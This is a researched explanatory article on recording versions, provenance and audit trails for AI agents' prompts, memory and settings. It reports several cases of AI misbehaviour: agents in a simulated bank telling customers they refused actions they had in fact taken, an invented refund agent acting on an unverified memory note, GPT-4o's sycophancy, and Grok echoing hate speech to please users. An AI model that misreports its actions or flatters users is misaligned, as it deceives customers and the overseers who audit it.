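# Provenance and Version History for AI Agents' Prompts, Memory and Configuration

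## What can change in an agent, and the records that can be kept of it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools over several steps, such as looking up an order, editing a file or paying out money. Its behaviour depends partly on the model, which changes only when a developer trains it further or replaces it. It also depends on the text and settings around the model, which an employee, an outside program or the agent itself can change at any time. Provenance is a record of where an item came from, and version history is a record of its earlier states. Incident investigators use these records to find out what instructions an agent had at the time of the incident. Researchers need them to repeat a result, and anyone who wants to hold a company to account needs them to find out who made a change and who approved it.

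### What an agent is made of

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. It takes in text and produces text. Everything it receives at one step is its context, and the code that assembles the context is the harness, or scaffolding. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that the harness provides the tools, decides what goes into the context, and keeps calling the model so that one action can follow another. The paper uses "agent" to mean the model and the harness combined.

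Changing an agent's weights requires more training, but most of its other parts can simply be edited, and AI companies now let developers set much of this by filling in a form. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, a guide for developers, lists a model, a system prompt, tools, connections to outside tool servers, and skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. The standard toolset allows every call unless the developer sets a different permission policy. Google's *Building Managed Agents* lists much the same parts: system instructions, tools, skills and files.

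The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer or operator puts before the user's messages. One edit to it can reach every user at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a case from May 2025 in which someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to direct a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, which the company attributed to changes in training. Both products suddenly behaved oddly, and users could not tell from the behavior alone that Grok's instructions had been edited while GPT-4o's weights had been altered.

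Instruction files and skills serve a similar purpose for agents that write software. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of adding one rule by giving models the same request with the old and new versions of a real skill file. In one case, the new version told the agent to read an index file before filing a note. With the new version, 43 of 80 answers from 16 models mentioned that file, compared with none with the old version. Across all test cases, an added rule raised compliance in a single answer by an average of 41 percentage points. The requests were designed so that the rule applied, and the models were given the whole file. Real tools load a skill's full text only when the agent decides it needs it, and agents working that way kept about half of the gain in actions taken.

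Tool descriptions are easier to overlook because they look like documentation. The model uses these short texts to work out what a tool does and when to call it. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), adding one sentence that recommended a tool as the most effective for its purpose made two models use it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without the sentence. Wording can also matter without such a recommendation. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the model Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of episodes under three wordings of the tool's description. The description also often belongs to another company. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the set of tools that a server offers may change over time. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026),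 the public registry of these servers keeps no versions of tool definitions, so a change in what a server's tools do is not recorded there.

Memory is text or data that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) varied memory and the surrounding code, among other things, in a simulated bank while holding the models fixed. Four models each worked through 156 customer cases in five of these setups, called harnesses. Adding eighty harmless entries of customer history raised the share of cases with a rule violation from 9.6% to 11.1%. Adding a reviewer, a second call to the same model that checks each action before it happens, lowered the share from 9.6% to 6.4%. One model handled 11.5 percentage points more cases correctly in its best harness than in its worst, while for another the harness made no detectable difference. The test of whether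 harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so that contrast is only suggestive. Still, a safety result for a model by itself is weak evidence about the agent a company builds from it.

These parts also change often. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked 2,303 instruction files for coding agents. Depending on the tool, 59% to 67% of the files changed after their creation, typically one to three days after the previous change. In a sample of 100 later changes, 92 altered the instructions, not just the layout.

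### Versions, diffs, commits, hashes and rollback

A version is a fixed state of an item, with a number or name that anyone can use to retrieve it later. A diff is a line-by-line comparison of two versions, which by convention marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. In one diff that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce, a one-word change corrects the agent's first command from `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`.

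A commit is a set of changes saved together in a version-control system such as Git, with an author's name, a time and usually a short message. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Huyut hashed the hypotheses and planned tests before the first run, so a reader can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan did not change after the results came in. The hash does not show whether the plan was good or who wrote it.

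Rollback means returning an item to an earlier version. It restores the text but does not undo anything the agent did in the meantime, such as paying out money.

### A refund of €90

An invented case helps show what each record contributes. A shop runs an agent that handles refunds. Its system prompt, version 7, lets it refund up to €50 without approval and requires a receipt. On Tuesday at 14:00 an employee moves the "production" label, a pointer to the version in use, from version 7 to version 8. Version 8 raises the limit to €100 and keeps the receipt rule. At 16:00 the agent saves a note to its memory that gold customers need no receipt, a claim it took from a customer's message. On Wednesday a gold customer without a receipt asks for a €90 refund, and the agent pays it.

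Two pieces of text changed within two hours, and neither change required a new model. An employee changed one deliberately, and the other changed through an ordinary conversation.

### Four kinds of record

Provenance is a record of an item's sources, the steps that made it and who carried them out. Version history is the ordered, retrievable series of an item's past states. An activity log records what an agent received and did during its runs. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of changes and approvals, kept so that someone else can check it.

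Usage is looser than these definitions suggest, especially for the last two. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, applies *audit log* to any chronological record of system activities, and the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, treats "audit log" and "audit trail" as the same thing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "audit trail" more narrowly, for a record that must connect technical changes with the decisions behind them, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. The narrower sense is more useful for agents because one system may well record what an agent did while no system records what somebody permitted.

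| Record | What it would hold about the refund | A question it answers | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The note's source (a customer's message), the session in which the agent saved it, and the time, 16:00 on Tuesday | Where did the rule about gold customers come from? | Is the rule true? |
| Version history | The full text of prompt versions 7 and 8 in order; if the shop also versions its memory, the memory before and after 16:00 | How does version 8 differ from version 7? | Did anyone approve the higher limit? |
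| Activity log | Wednesday's request, the text that the model received, the €90 refund call and the reply to the customer | What did the agent pay, and to whom? | Who raised the limit? |
| Audit trail | The move of the label from 7 to 8 at 14:00 on Tuesday, with the employee's name, the reason given and the approver, or a blank where the approver should be | Who put version 8 into use, and on whose authority? | Why did the agent pay without a receipt? |

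Version histories and audit trails are easy to confuse because both list changes in order. Anthropic's service numbers each saved version of an agent's configuration, and a developer can fetch the full list. The sample record in its guide shows when the configuration was created and updated but has no field for an author or approver, though a team could record these in a free-form notes field. The shop could use such a history to prove that the limit rose to €100 and still not know whether the employee had permission.

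An activity log has to cover actions as well as conversation. In Huyut's simulated bank, 287 cases involved a violation, and in 26% of those the agent's message denied what it had just done. Typically, the agent processed a customer's withdrawal from a loan agreement after the 14-day limit, then told the customer that the period had expired and it could not process the withdrawal. The customer's second message came from a script that assumed a refusal, which may have invited the denial, so Huyut treats the 26% as approximate. Even at half that rate, a company that keeps only chat transcripts would record some wrongful payments as correct refusals.

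Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for an audit trail with a hypothetical bank. A customer follows the advice of the bank's mortgage assistant, and the underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable. To review the case, the bank needs to know which model version was serving customers, which prompt templates and settings were active, what approvals covered the release, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, they write, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, software-release logs, configuration files and email threads. The refund shop's audit trail would cover moving the label, because that is a recognised kind of change that someone is supposed to authorise. The memory note also changed the rules the agent works under, but it will not be in the trail unless the shop treats memory writes as changes that need approval.

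### The W3C model of provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 as a general standard for exchanging provenance records between different systems. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the formal definition, describes provenance using three kinds of thing. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

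The change on Tuesday afternoon needs one of each. In a simplified form of the standard's notation:

```
entity(production_label_at_version_8)
activity(move_label_Tuesday_1400)
agent(shop_employee)

wasGeneratedBy(production_label_at_version_8, move_label_Tuesday_1400, -)
wasAssociatedWith(move_label_Tuesday_1400, shop_employee, -)
```

The first three lines are the nodes of a small graph and the last two are the arrows between them; a dash marks optional detail left out. The arrows run from the later thing to the earlier one, so a reader starts from the result and works back. PROV deliberately treats the label pointing at version 8 as a new entity, even though the label already existed. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains that each revision of a document counts as a new entity, which the record can link to the one before. In the formal definition's example, a car in Boston and the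 same car after someone drives it to Cambridge are two entities. Without this rule, a graph could not distinguish the label on Tuesday morning from the label on Wednesday.

The word "agent" can be misleading here because PROV uses it for people and organizations as well as software. The employee and the shop are both agents, and the employee can act on the shop's behalf while the shop keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The refund agent is also an agent in PROV's sense. It is responsible for the activity of saving the memory note, which used one entity, the customer's message, and generated another, the note.

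*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard along these lines. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, prompts and responses as entities, and each model call as an activity. The team designed it around a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which an agent chooses the control settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so one bad answer can spoil many layers. The provenance graph lets an engineer trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and sensor data behind it. The first implementation stored only an identifier and a name about the agent itself, although the scheme can also record the version-control state of the agent's model and tools.

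A PROV record is also only someone's account of what happened. *The PROV Data Model*, in the documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard, warns that two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both will be valid PROV. If the refund agent recorded "store policy" as the source of its note, the entry would be well formed even though the source was wrong.

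Suppose the shop's graph is accurate and shows that Wednesday's run used both prompt version 8 and the memory note. It would have arrows from the refund to the new limit and to the note about gold customers, but it would not show which of them, if either, led the agent to pay. In PROV, use does not establish influence. The standard gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Influence is also different from justification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of tracing methods for agents, that a false memory item can cause an action without justifying it.

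## How model and prompt tools keep versions

The refund shop can compare prompt versions 7 and 8 only because some system stored both texts under identifiers that still retrieve them. A version's identifier must always lead to the same content, and that content must still exist. The "production" label doesn't identify a version because it led to version 7 on Tuesday morning and version 8 that afternoon. A deleted prompt's hash doesn't either, because nobody can recover the text from it, although it can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine.

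Git computes a commit's identifier from the saved files, the author's name, the message and the previous commit, so a different text cannot appear under the same identifier. Many prompt tools instead number versions in order. "Version 8" is whatever text the tool's database stores under that number, and users have to trust whoever runs the database not to change it.

### What machine-learning teams already kept

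MLOps, the engineering practice of running machine-learning systems, took shape in companies that trained their own models. A bank that retrains a fraud detector every month may find that the March model misses cases the February model caught. The cause could be new training data, a code change, a different setting, or the wrong file on the server. Engineers therefore learned to keep versions of the data, code, settings and model files. They save a snapshot of the data, usually outside Git because datasets are too large for it, and store the snapshot's hash with the code. For each training run, they record the settings, random seed and resulting scores. The finished model file goes into a model registry, which numbers it and links it to its training run. An engineer can then trace the file on the server back to the data and code that produced it.

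Prompts had no obvious place in this system because people write them and no training run produces them. A company that rents its model from a provider may do no training at all. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers typically put prompts straight into their application's source code. Git kept those prompts as lines of a program, so a prompt had no name, version number or history of its own. Prompts were also often in pieces, because developers split one prompt across several variables and joined them only when calling the model.

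A stored prompt may also be only a template, with gaps that the program fills when it runs. The open-source project pyspark-ai uses one to have the model pick a reputable website from a list of search results, and the program fills in the query and the results. Two runs of the same version can therefore send the model quite different text, which makes it harder to reconstruct what was live.

### A prompt registry, step by step

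A prompt registry is a database of named prompts that an application consults while it runs. The steps below follow MLflow's *Prompt Registry*, part of the documentation for an open-source platform that began as a tool for recording training runs. In simplified form, the shop's change on Tuesday would look like this:

```
register_prompt(name="refund-agent", template="...",
                commit_message="Raise limit to 100 euros")
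set_prompt_alias(name="refund-agent", alias="production", version=8)
load_prompt("prompts:/refund-agent@production")
```

The `register_prompt` command saves the new text, and the registry gives it the next version number. Each version is immutable, which means nobody can edit its text after it is saved. Correcting a typo in version 8, for example, creates version 9.

The guarantee covers the prompt's text but not the model settings. MLflow lets a team store the model's name and temperature, which controls how random the output is, alongside the prompt, and its documentation presents this as a way to reproduce earlier experiments. But these settings can be edited without creating a new version. One example in the documentation changes version 1 from gpt-4 at temperature 0.7 to gpt-4-turbo at 0.8. A researcher who reports using "prompt version 1" has therefore identified the text but not necessarily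 the model.

The commit message is an optional note on what changed. The registry can also show two versions side by side and highlight the differences, so a colleague would see that €50 had become €100. A diff is less helpful when the problem is in a line that didn't change. In one project that Tafreshipour and colleagues examined, a developer reduced the chunk size in a code-writing instruction from 400 lines to 150, but didn't update the prompt's last line, which still called for the next 400. The researchers confirmed 15 contradictions of this general kind among 1,262 prompt changes.

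An alias is a movable label that points to one version. The shop's application requests "production" and receives whichever version the label points to, so the employee can put version 8 into use without releasing new software, and can return to version 7 by moving the label back. An application caches a numbered version indefinitely by default, because its text cannot change, but caches a prompt loaded by alias for only 60 seconds. The reserved alias "latest" always points to the newest version, so an application that uses it will pick up every saved draft.

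The last step is to link prompts to evaluation runs, in which a team tries a prompt on a set of test cases and scores the answers. Databricks' *Prompt Registry*, a guide to the hosted service from the company that created the platform, lists links from prompts to experiments and evaluation results among the service's features. With these links, the shop could see the scores for versions 7 and 8 before choosing between them. The links are optional, and the guide's quick-start example registers a prompt and immediately points "production" at it without evaluating it first.

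### Git and two other services

MLflow's *Manage Prompt Lifecycles* argues against simply using Git because a project holds many prompts among its other files, which makes it hard to follow one prompt through the shared history. This is a fair objection when prompts are strings inside code, but a team that gives each prompt its own file can view that file's history alone in Git. A single commit also holds both the prompt and the code that fills in its placeholders. A separate registry does not provide this, so a prompt version might contain a placeholder that the running code does not fill.

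The better argument for a registry is that it lets more people change prompts. Langfuse, a platform for developing and monitoring applications built on language models, advertises that product managers can edit and deploy prompts without a software release. In the demonstration in Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control*, the user promotes version 12 to production in three clicks, then selects version 9 and promotes that. In Git, the same change would often go through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can discuss and approve before anyone merges it. A team that moves its prompts from Git into a registry may therefore lose that review unless it sets up another.

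Langfuse added a comparison view in January 2025. Users can review their changes before saving a new version (Hassieb, 2025, *Track changes between prompt versions*). This helps an author catch mistakes, but it does not require a second person to check the changes.

LangSmith, a competing service from LangChain, calls its versions commits. According to LangChain's *Manage prompts*, a team assigns commits to environments named Staging and Production, and a prompt's owners control who can promote a commit or delete the prompt. LangChain's *Prompt tags in LangSmith for version control* explains that teams can also attach their own tags, such as "dev", "staging" or "v2", and move a tag from one commit to another. The tag "v2" is therefore an alias, even though it looks like a version number, and an investigator who finds it in a report needs the report's date to work out which commit it referred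 to.

| Tool | What has versions | Author and reason required? | Approval recorded? | Past alias positions kept? | Can users delete versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Prompt text; attached model settings stay editable | No, both are optional | No approval step described | No history described | Yes, one at a time |
| LangChain (LangSmith) | Prompts, as commits | Neither is a required input when a program saves a commit | Unclear; owners limit who can promote | Unclear | Whole prompts, yes; single commits unclear |
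| Langfuse | Prompts, as numbered versions | Unclear; Enterprise logs record the acting user or key | Unclear; some plans limit who can move a label | Enterprise logs record each label change | Whole prompts, yes; Enterprise logs record the deletion |
| Git, one file per prompt | Every file in the project, including code | A name and a message by default, but Git does not check either | Not by Git itself; hosting services can record reviews | Only in a local log, for 90 days by default | Yes, by rewriting history, which changes the identifiers of later commits |

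### How often developers explain a change

Researchers can use public repositories, the project folders that developers share through services such as GitHub, to check what people write when a tool lets them explain their changes. In an early study, Tafreshipour and colleagues followed prompts in 243 Python projects up to August 2024. Of 931 commit messages that accompanied a prompt change, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt at all, and 142 of those were about as general as "Update prompts". Only 62, about 7% of the total, gave any specifics, and some of these described the change without giving a reason for it. A language model picked out the relevant messages, so the counts could be slightly off.

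A more recent study looked at a different kind of project, coding agents, and found that developers explained their changes much more often. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five agents with the same one-line prompt and intercepted each one's first request to its main model, which showed the instructions and tool definitions that the agent adds by itself. For the four agents with public source code, they traced the differences between releases to 496 pull requests and standalone commits. Developers gave some reason in 90% of these. In 48% they explained the change to the instructions or tools, and in the other 42% they explained only the accompanying software change, such as a new feature.

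The difference from 2024 does not show that habits improved, because Paixão and colleagues read pull-request descriptions, review discussions and linked issues as well as commit messages, and they studied widely used products with professional teams. Whether a change went through a pull request also seems to matter, since developers gave no reason in 38% of the standalone commits, compared with 7% of the pull requests. People may skip pull requests mainly for changes too small to need explaining. But if discussion prompts developers to give reasons, a registry with a "save" button and an optional message will probably collect fewer of them.

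Even a stated reason can leave out what a safety reviewer would most want to know. Of the changes to text about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations, 24 had a stated reason. That reason was safety in two cases and the model's behaviour in 13.

Some developers put the reason in the instruction itself. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of them. In an average repository, 74.0% of the directives in those files gave no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any directive. These are estimates, because language models classified the directives and one person checked a small sample. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, found that only 0.9% of instructions recorded why their author added them. The two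 results are compatible because Chakrabarti's measure is narrower. "Use short functions because they are easier to test" gives a reason, but a later reader still cannot tell what problem led somebody to write it.

Chakrabarti argues that instructions are hard to delete when the reasons for them weren't recorded. Suppose a file has two rules that each prevent the same mistake. Removing either one causes no trouble, so both look unnecessary, but removing both brings the mistake back. To be certain which rules are needed, a developer would have to test all 2ⁿ combinations of a file's *n* instructions, or about 550 billion for the study's median file, which has 39. A note saying why each rule exists would avoid most of that work.

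The histories fit this account. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale. They read 100 later commits by hand and found that 66 added instructions and no more than 19 removed any. Their maintenance analysis did not measure whether developers explained the changes.

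To test the cause directly, Chakrabarti had a language model reconstruct a hidden set of requirements by repeatedly editing a prompt and seeing which requirements failed. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211% larger than the reference set. Prompts with comments explaining each instruction were 1.4% larger and met the same share of the requirements. In a 15-round test the gap was smaller, with prompts 56% larger than the reference set without comments and 13% larger with them. These were artificial tasks with automatic checks, and a developer working on a real agent seldom gets such clear feedback. Still, the result is a practical reason to require an explanation with each new version, because the next person to edit the prompt will need it even if no investigator does.

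Diffs may not be enough to work out afterwards why someone changed a rule. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) classified 1,540 changes to coding agents' rules in 83 projects, using the diffs, the commit messages and the other files that changed at the same time. The most common apparent purposes were adding new context (29.35%) and enriching what was already there (26.22%). Of the 99 developers they surveyed, 77.78% said they mainly changed rules to correct the AI's errors. The respondents did not necessarily make the changes in the sample, so the two results need not match. But an added line looks much the same in a diff whether the developer planned it carefully or wrote it in response to the agent's mistakes.

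Estimates of how often these files change also differ, mainly because the studies count different things. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the 448 files whose histories they examined. Zarzycki found later edits in 81.8% of repositories' instruction sets. Shanto and colleagues used a dataset of pull requests submitted by AI coding agents, which misses edits that people made directly, so Zarzycki's figure is probably more accurate for popular projects.

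Two instruction files can also conflict even when each has a complete version history, and reading either history alone won't reveal the conflict. Dawarich, an open-source application for recording a person's location history, has one instruction file that tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier and another that requires Biome instead. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different files in the same repository and judged that 16.1% of the pairs would lead agents to behave differently.

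### Whether a registry is an audit trail

Vendors often present prompt registries as tools for accountability, and Databricks lists audit trails among the benefits of its registry. To serve as an audit trail, a registry would have to record the changes that matter, show when each took effect, identify who made it and who approved it, and keep the records long enough for someone to review them.

Coverage is the weakest part of a registry, because it holds only the prompts that a team puts into it, and much of what the model reads may come from elsewhere. In the last release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that Paixão and colleagues captured, the system prompt made up 13% of the first request and tool definitions 77%. One earlier release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release, a day later, restored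 them. A history of the system prompt alone could have missed both changes. Developers can also give an agent new instructions without editing any prompt file, by changing one line of code so that the agent loads a different file. A registry also would not contain the refund agent's note about gold customers, because the agent saved it to memory.

A version takes effect when the alias moves to it. Version 8 may have been in the registry for weeks before Tuesday, so an investigator who wants to know when the €100 limit came into force needs the date the alias moved, not the date the version was created. MLflow's documentation describes how to create an alias and switch it to another version, but describes no record of where the alias pointed before. If the shop has only the alias's current position, it can see on Wednesday that version 8 is in production but cannot tell from the registry whether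 it already was on Monday.

The recorded author's name may also be wrong or missing. In MLflow, it is an ordinary text tag that whoever saves the version can fill in or leave out. The documentation's examples register a prompt with the author "author@example.com", later set the author of version 1 to "alice", and then delete the tag. A name that the system takes from the user's login would be better evidence. Git commits have the same problem, since the author's name comes from a setting on the author's own computer. Commits also may not show that an AI system wrote the text. Zarzycki found signs of AI involvement in 24.5% of 106,279 commits to agent instruction files, but the true share is probably higher because some tools leave no mark and some projects forbid such marks.

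The tools mostly leave it to teams to record why a change was made and who approved it. Microsoft's *Create and edit prompts*, a guide to the same registry on Microsoft's cloud, marks the commit message and tags as optional, and its instructions for the web interface are just to type the prompt and click "Save". Permission controls limit who can make a change, but they do not show that anyone else reviewed and approved it. Langfuse, for example, lets administrators on some of its paid plans protect the "production" label so that ordinary members cannot move it.

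Microsoft's guide states that versioning "maintains complete history", while the Databricks guide to the same registry lists a function for deleting prompts or specific versions. Both statements can be true if a team never uses that function. An outside investigator needs to know who has permission to delete versions, because a version that nobody can change may still be deleted.

The audit trails that Databricks mentions come from Unity Catalog, its separate system for controlling access to data and other assets, not from the list of prompt versions. Langfuse also keeps its audit log separate from its prompt versions. The log, available on Enterprise plans, records when someone creates, edits, deletes or relabels a prompt, which user or API key was responsible, and the complete state before and after. (An API key is a password that a program uses, so a key shared by several employees would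 not identify one of them.) With that log, the shop could see that the label moved from version 7 to version 8 and which account moved it, though it might still have to ask the employee why, and who had agreed. A shop on a cheaper plan would have the same two versions and label, but not the log.

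## Which configuration was running at a given moment

Even with a complete log of when the "production" label moved, the shop would not know exactly what its agent received on Wednesday. The effective configuration is the set of prompts, memory and settings used in a particular run. Software picks some of the files in a repository, fills in the gaps, adds text from elsewhere and sends the result to a model, so two runs that start from the same files can have different effective configurations.

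### How stored files and running agents come apart

After an alias moves, servers may briefly run different versions. If it moves at 14:00 on Tuesday, a server that caches the alias for 60 seconds may keep using version 7 until almost 14:01, while another that checked just after 14:00 is already using the new version, which allows refunds of €100.

Companies also run several configurations at once on purpose. A feature flag turns on some behaviour for chosen users without a software release, and a staged rollout gives a new version to a small share of users first. If the shop had tried version 8 on a tenth of its customers, the repository would hold both versions, and only a record of who was in which group would show which limit applied to a refund. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, Claude chats with web search turned on use different versions of the prompt from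 the one the company publishes.

The harness can change what reaches the model even when the files stay the same. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents identical rules in several ways and counted how often the agents obeyed. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md but ignores one named AGENTS.md. Putting the rules in AGENTS.md instead reduced compliance from four runs out of four to none in three of the nine tasks. Git would record that change only as a renamed file. Swapping the model inside another agent, Codex, made no difference in any task. These counts are rough because each task had only four runs.

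When an agent searches its memory, the wording of the request is another source of variation because it affects which entries the search returns. A full history of the memory store would therefore not show which entries reached the model. In a test on linked coding tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the best of three memory systems delivered only 79% of the shared histories to every related task on the first attempt.

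The model itself can also change while its name stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a provider's model. Some APIs return the generated token (a word or part of one) together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, which are the logarithms of the chances that the model gave them. Every hour the team sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token back. The numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, partly because servers process requests in batches with other people's. The team therefore averaged each candidate's log probability over 24 samples, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean gap between the two sets of averages across all *n* candidates:

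S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

They flagged a change at an endpoint (one model at one provider) only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. They flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

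The team had no confirmed list of changes to check these results against. Of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or server software, but any of these could change the result for a researcher trying to repeat an experiment.

### A configuration fingerprint

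A company can record the effective configuration of each run with a configuration fingerprint, a single hash computed from everything that went into it. In outline:

```
parts = {
  "model":    hash(model_identifier),
  "prompt":   hash(assembled_prompt),
  "tools":    hash(tool_descriptions),
  "memory":   hash(memory_snapshot),
  "settings": hash(settings)
}
fingerprint = hash(parts)
save(run_id, time, parts, fingerprint)
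```

If any part changes, so does the fingerprint. The separate hashes show which part it was. For the refund agent, the records would look like this, with letters standing in for the long strings:

| Run | Prompt | Memory | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 13:00 | Version 7 | Without the note | A |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Version 8 | Without the note | B |
| Wednesday, the €90 refund | Version 8 | With the note | C |

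The shop could see at once that the agent's configuration changed twice before the refund, and that the second change was in memory. It could also find every other run with fingerprint C and check any refunds from those runs.

The program has to compute the hashes just before it sends the request, after all other code has added its text. It should also write the parts in a fixed order, so that the same tools listed in a different order don't look like a change. If a prompt includes the current time and the program hashes it only after filling that in, almost every run will have a different fingerprint. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a placeholder for the current date and time near the end of one of Claude's published prompts. Hashing the template and the inserted values separately avoids this problem.

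A fingerprint cannot detect a provider's silent update, because the program can hash only the model name it was given. Nobody can recover text from a hash, so the shop must also keep the text itself. Otherwise, if someone deletes the gold-customer note on Thursday, the shop will have no record of what the memory contained on Wednesday. The shop can store each distinct prompt or memory snapshot once, under its own hash, and have thousands of runs refer to the same copy.

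An agent may also write to memory during a run and read the new entry a few steps later. A fingerprint taken only at the start would miss this change, so such an agent needs a fingerprint for each call to the model.

### Tracing standards

Companies can keep these records using OpenTelemetry, an existing open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation such as a call to a model, and linked spans form a trace of the whole run. Its conventions for generative AI give the fields common names, so tools from different companies can read the same trace.

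OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the system prompt and tool definitions but marks both as "Opt-In", so software records them only if somebody turns them on. Prompts can be long and contain customers' personal details, so it is reasonable to leave these fields off by default. But a team that keeps the default may have a detailed trace of an incident without the instructions the agent was following. A fingerprint is short and contains no readable text, so a team could add it to every span as a custom field and keep the full content in a more restricted store.

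The format is also still changing. An April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the system-prompt field as "Development" and the server-port field as "Stable". According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with combined fields because long conversations had produced too many events to search easily. The next three releases added tool definitions, support for the Model Context Protocol and a span for retrieval. By June, OpenTelemetry had moved these fields to a separate repository. Anyone comparing old and new traces needs to know which version of the conventions each trace follows.

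### Giving a set of memory files its own identity

Zhang and colleagues built Memorix, an experimental memory system, to record which files an agent was given. It stores each memory file under its hash, so an edited file gets a new identifier and the old text remains retrievable. A Derivation is a chosen group of files at fixed versions, with its own identifier. One or more Derivations make up an Environment, which the agent sees as an ordinary folder. Changing any part creates a new Environment and leaves the earlier one intact. A movable pointer in the project determines which Environment is active, and each run can record the identifier of the Environment it received.

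When a source file changes, Memorix marks any selection that used the old version as stale, and the change reaches the agent only after the user accepts it. If the refund shop kept its rules about customers in such a file, the agent's edit on Tuesday afternoon would not have affected Wednesday's refund unless someone had accepted it first.

Agents using Memorix, which fixes the selection in advance, solved 64.6% of coding tasks, compared with 59.6% for the best system that searched its memory afresh each time and 44.4% for agents without memory. File versions also affected performance. Zhang and colleagues found that agents passed 37.8% of tasks when given documentation for the wrong version of the Torch programming library, compared with 75.6% with the right documentation and 71.1% with none.

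An Environment's identifier covers the files the agent can access. The activity log is needed to determine which of them it opened. The identifier does not cover text that the harness adds on its own, because that text is not part of the Environment.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on X when users tag it. After the unauthorised change of May 2025, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so outsiders could follow later edits. PolitiFact reported that the company changed the published prompts over the 4 July weekend. The new version included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* dates the update to Sunday, but a programmer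 interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) put it on Monday.

A second change followed, which nobody outside xAI could see. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, 7 July, xAI updated code that handled posts before they reached Grok's model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that this update added instructions the company had already retired. On Tuesday Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about a user's surname. xAI noticed the problem that morning and disabled Grok's replies later in the day, after the old instructions had been active for about 16 hours.

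xAI's engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the behaviour. They blamed three lines. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to please the user and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

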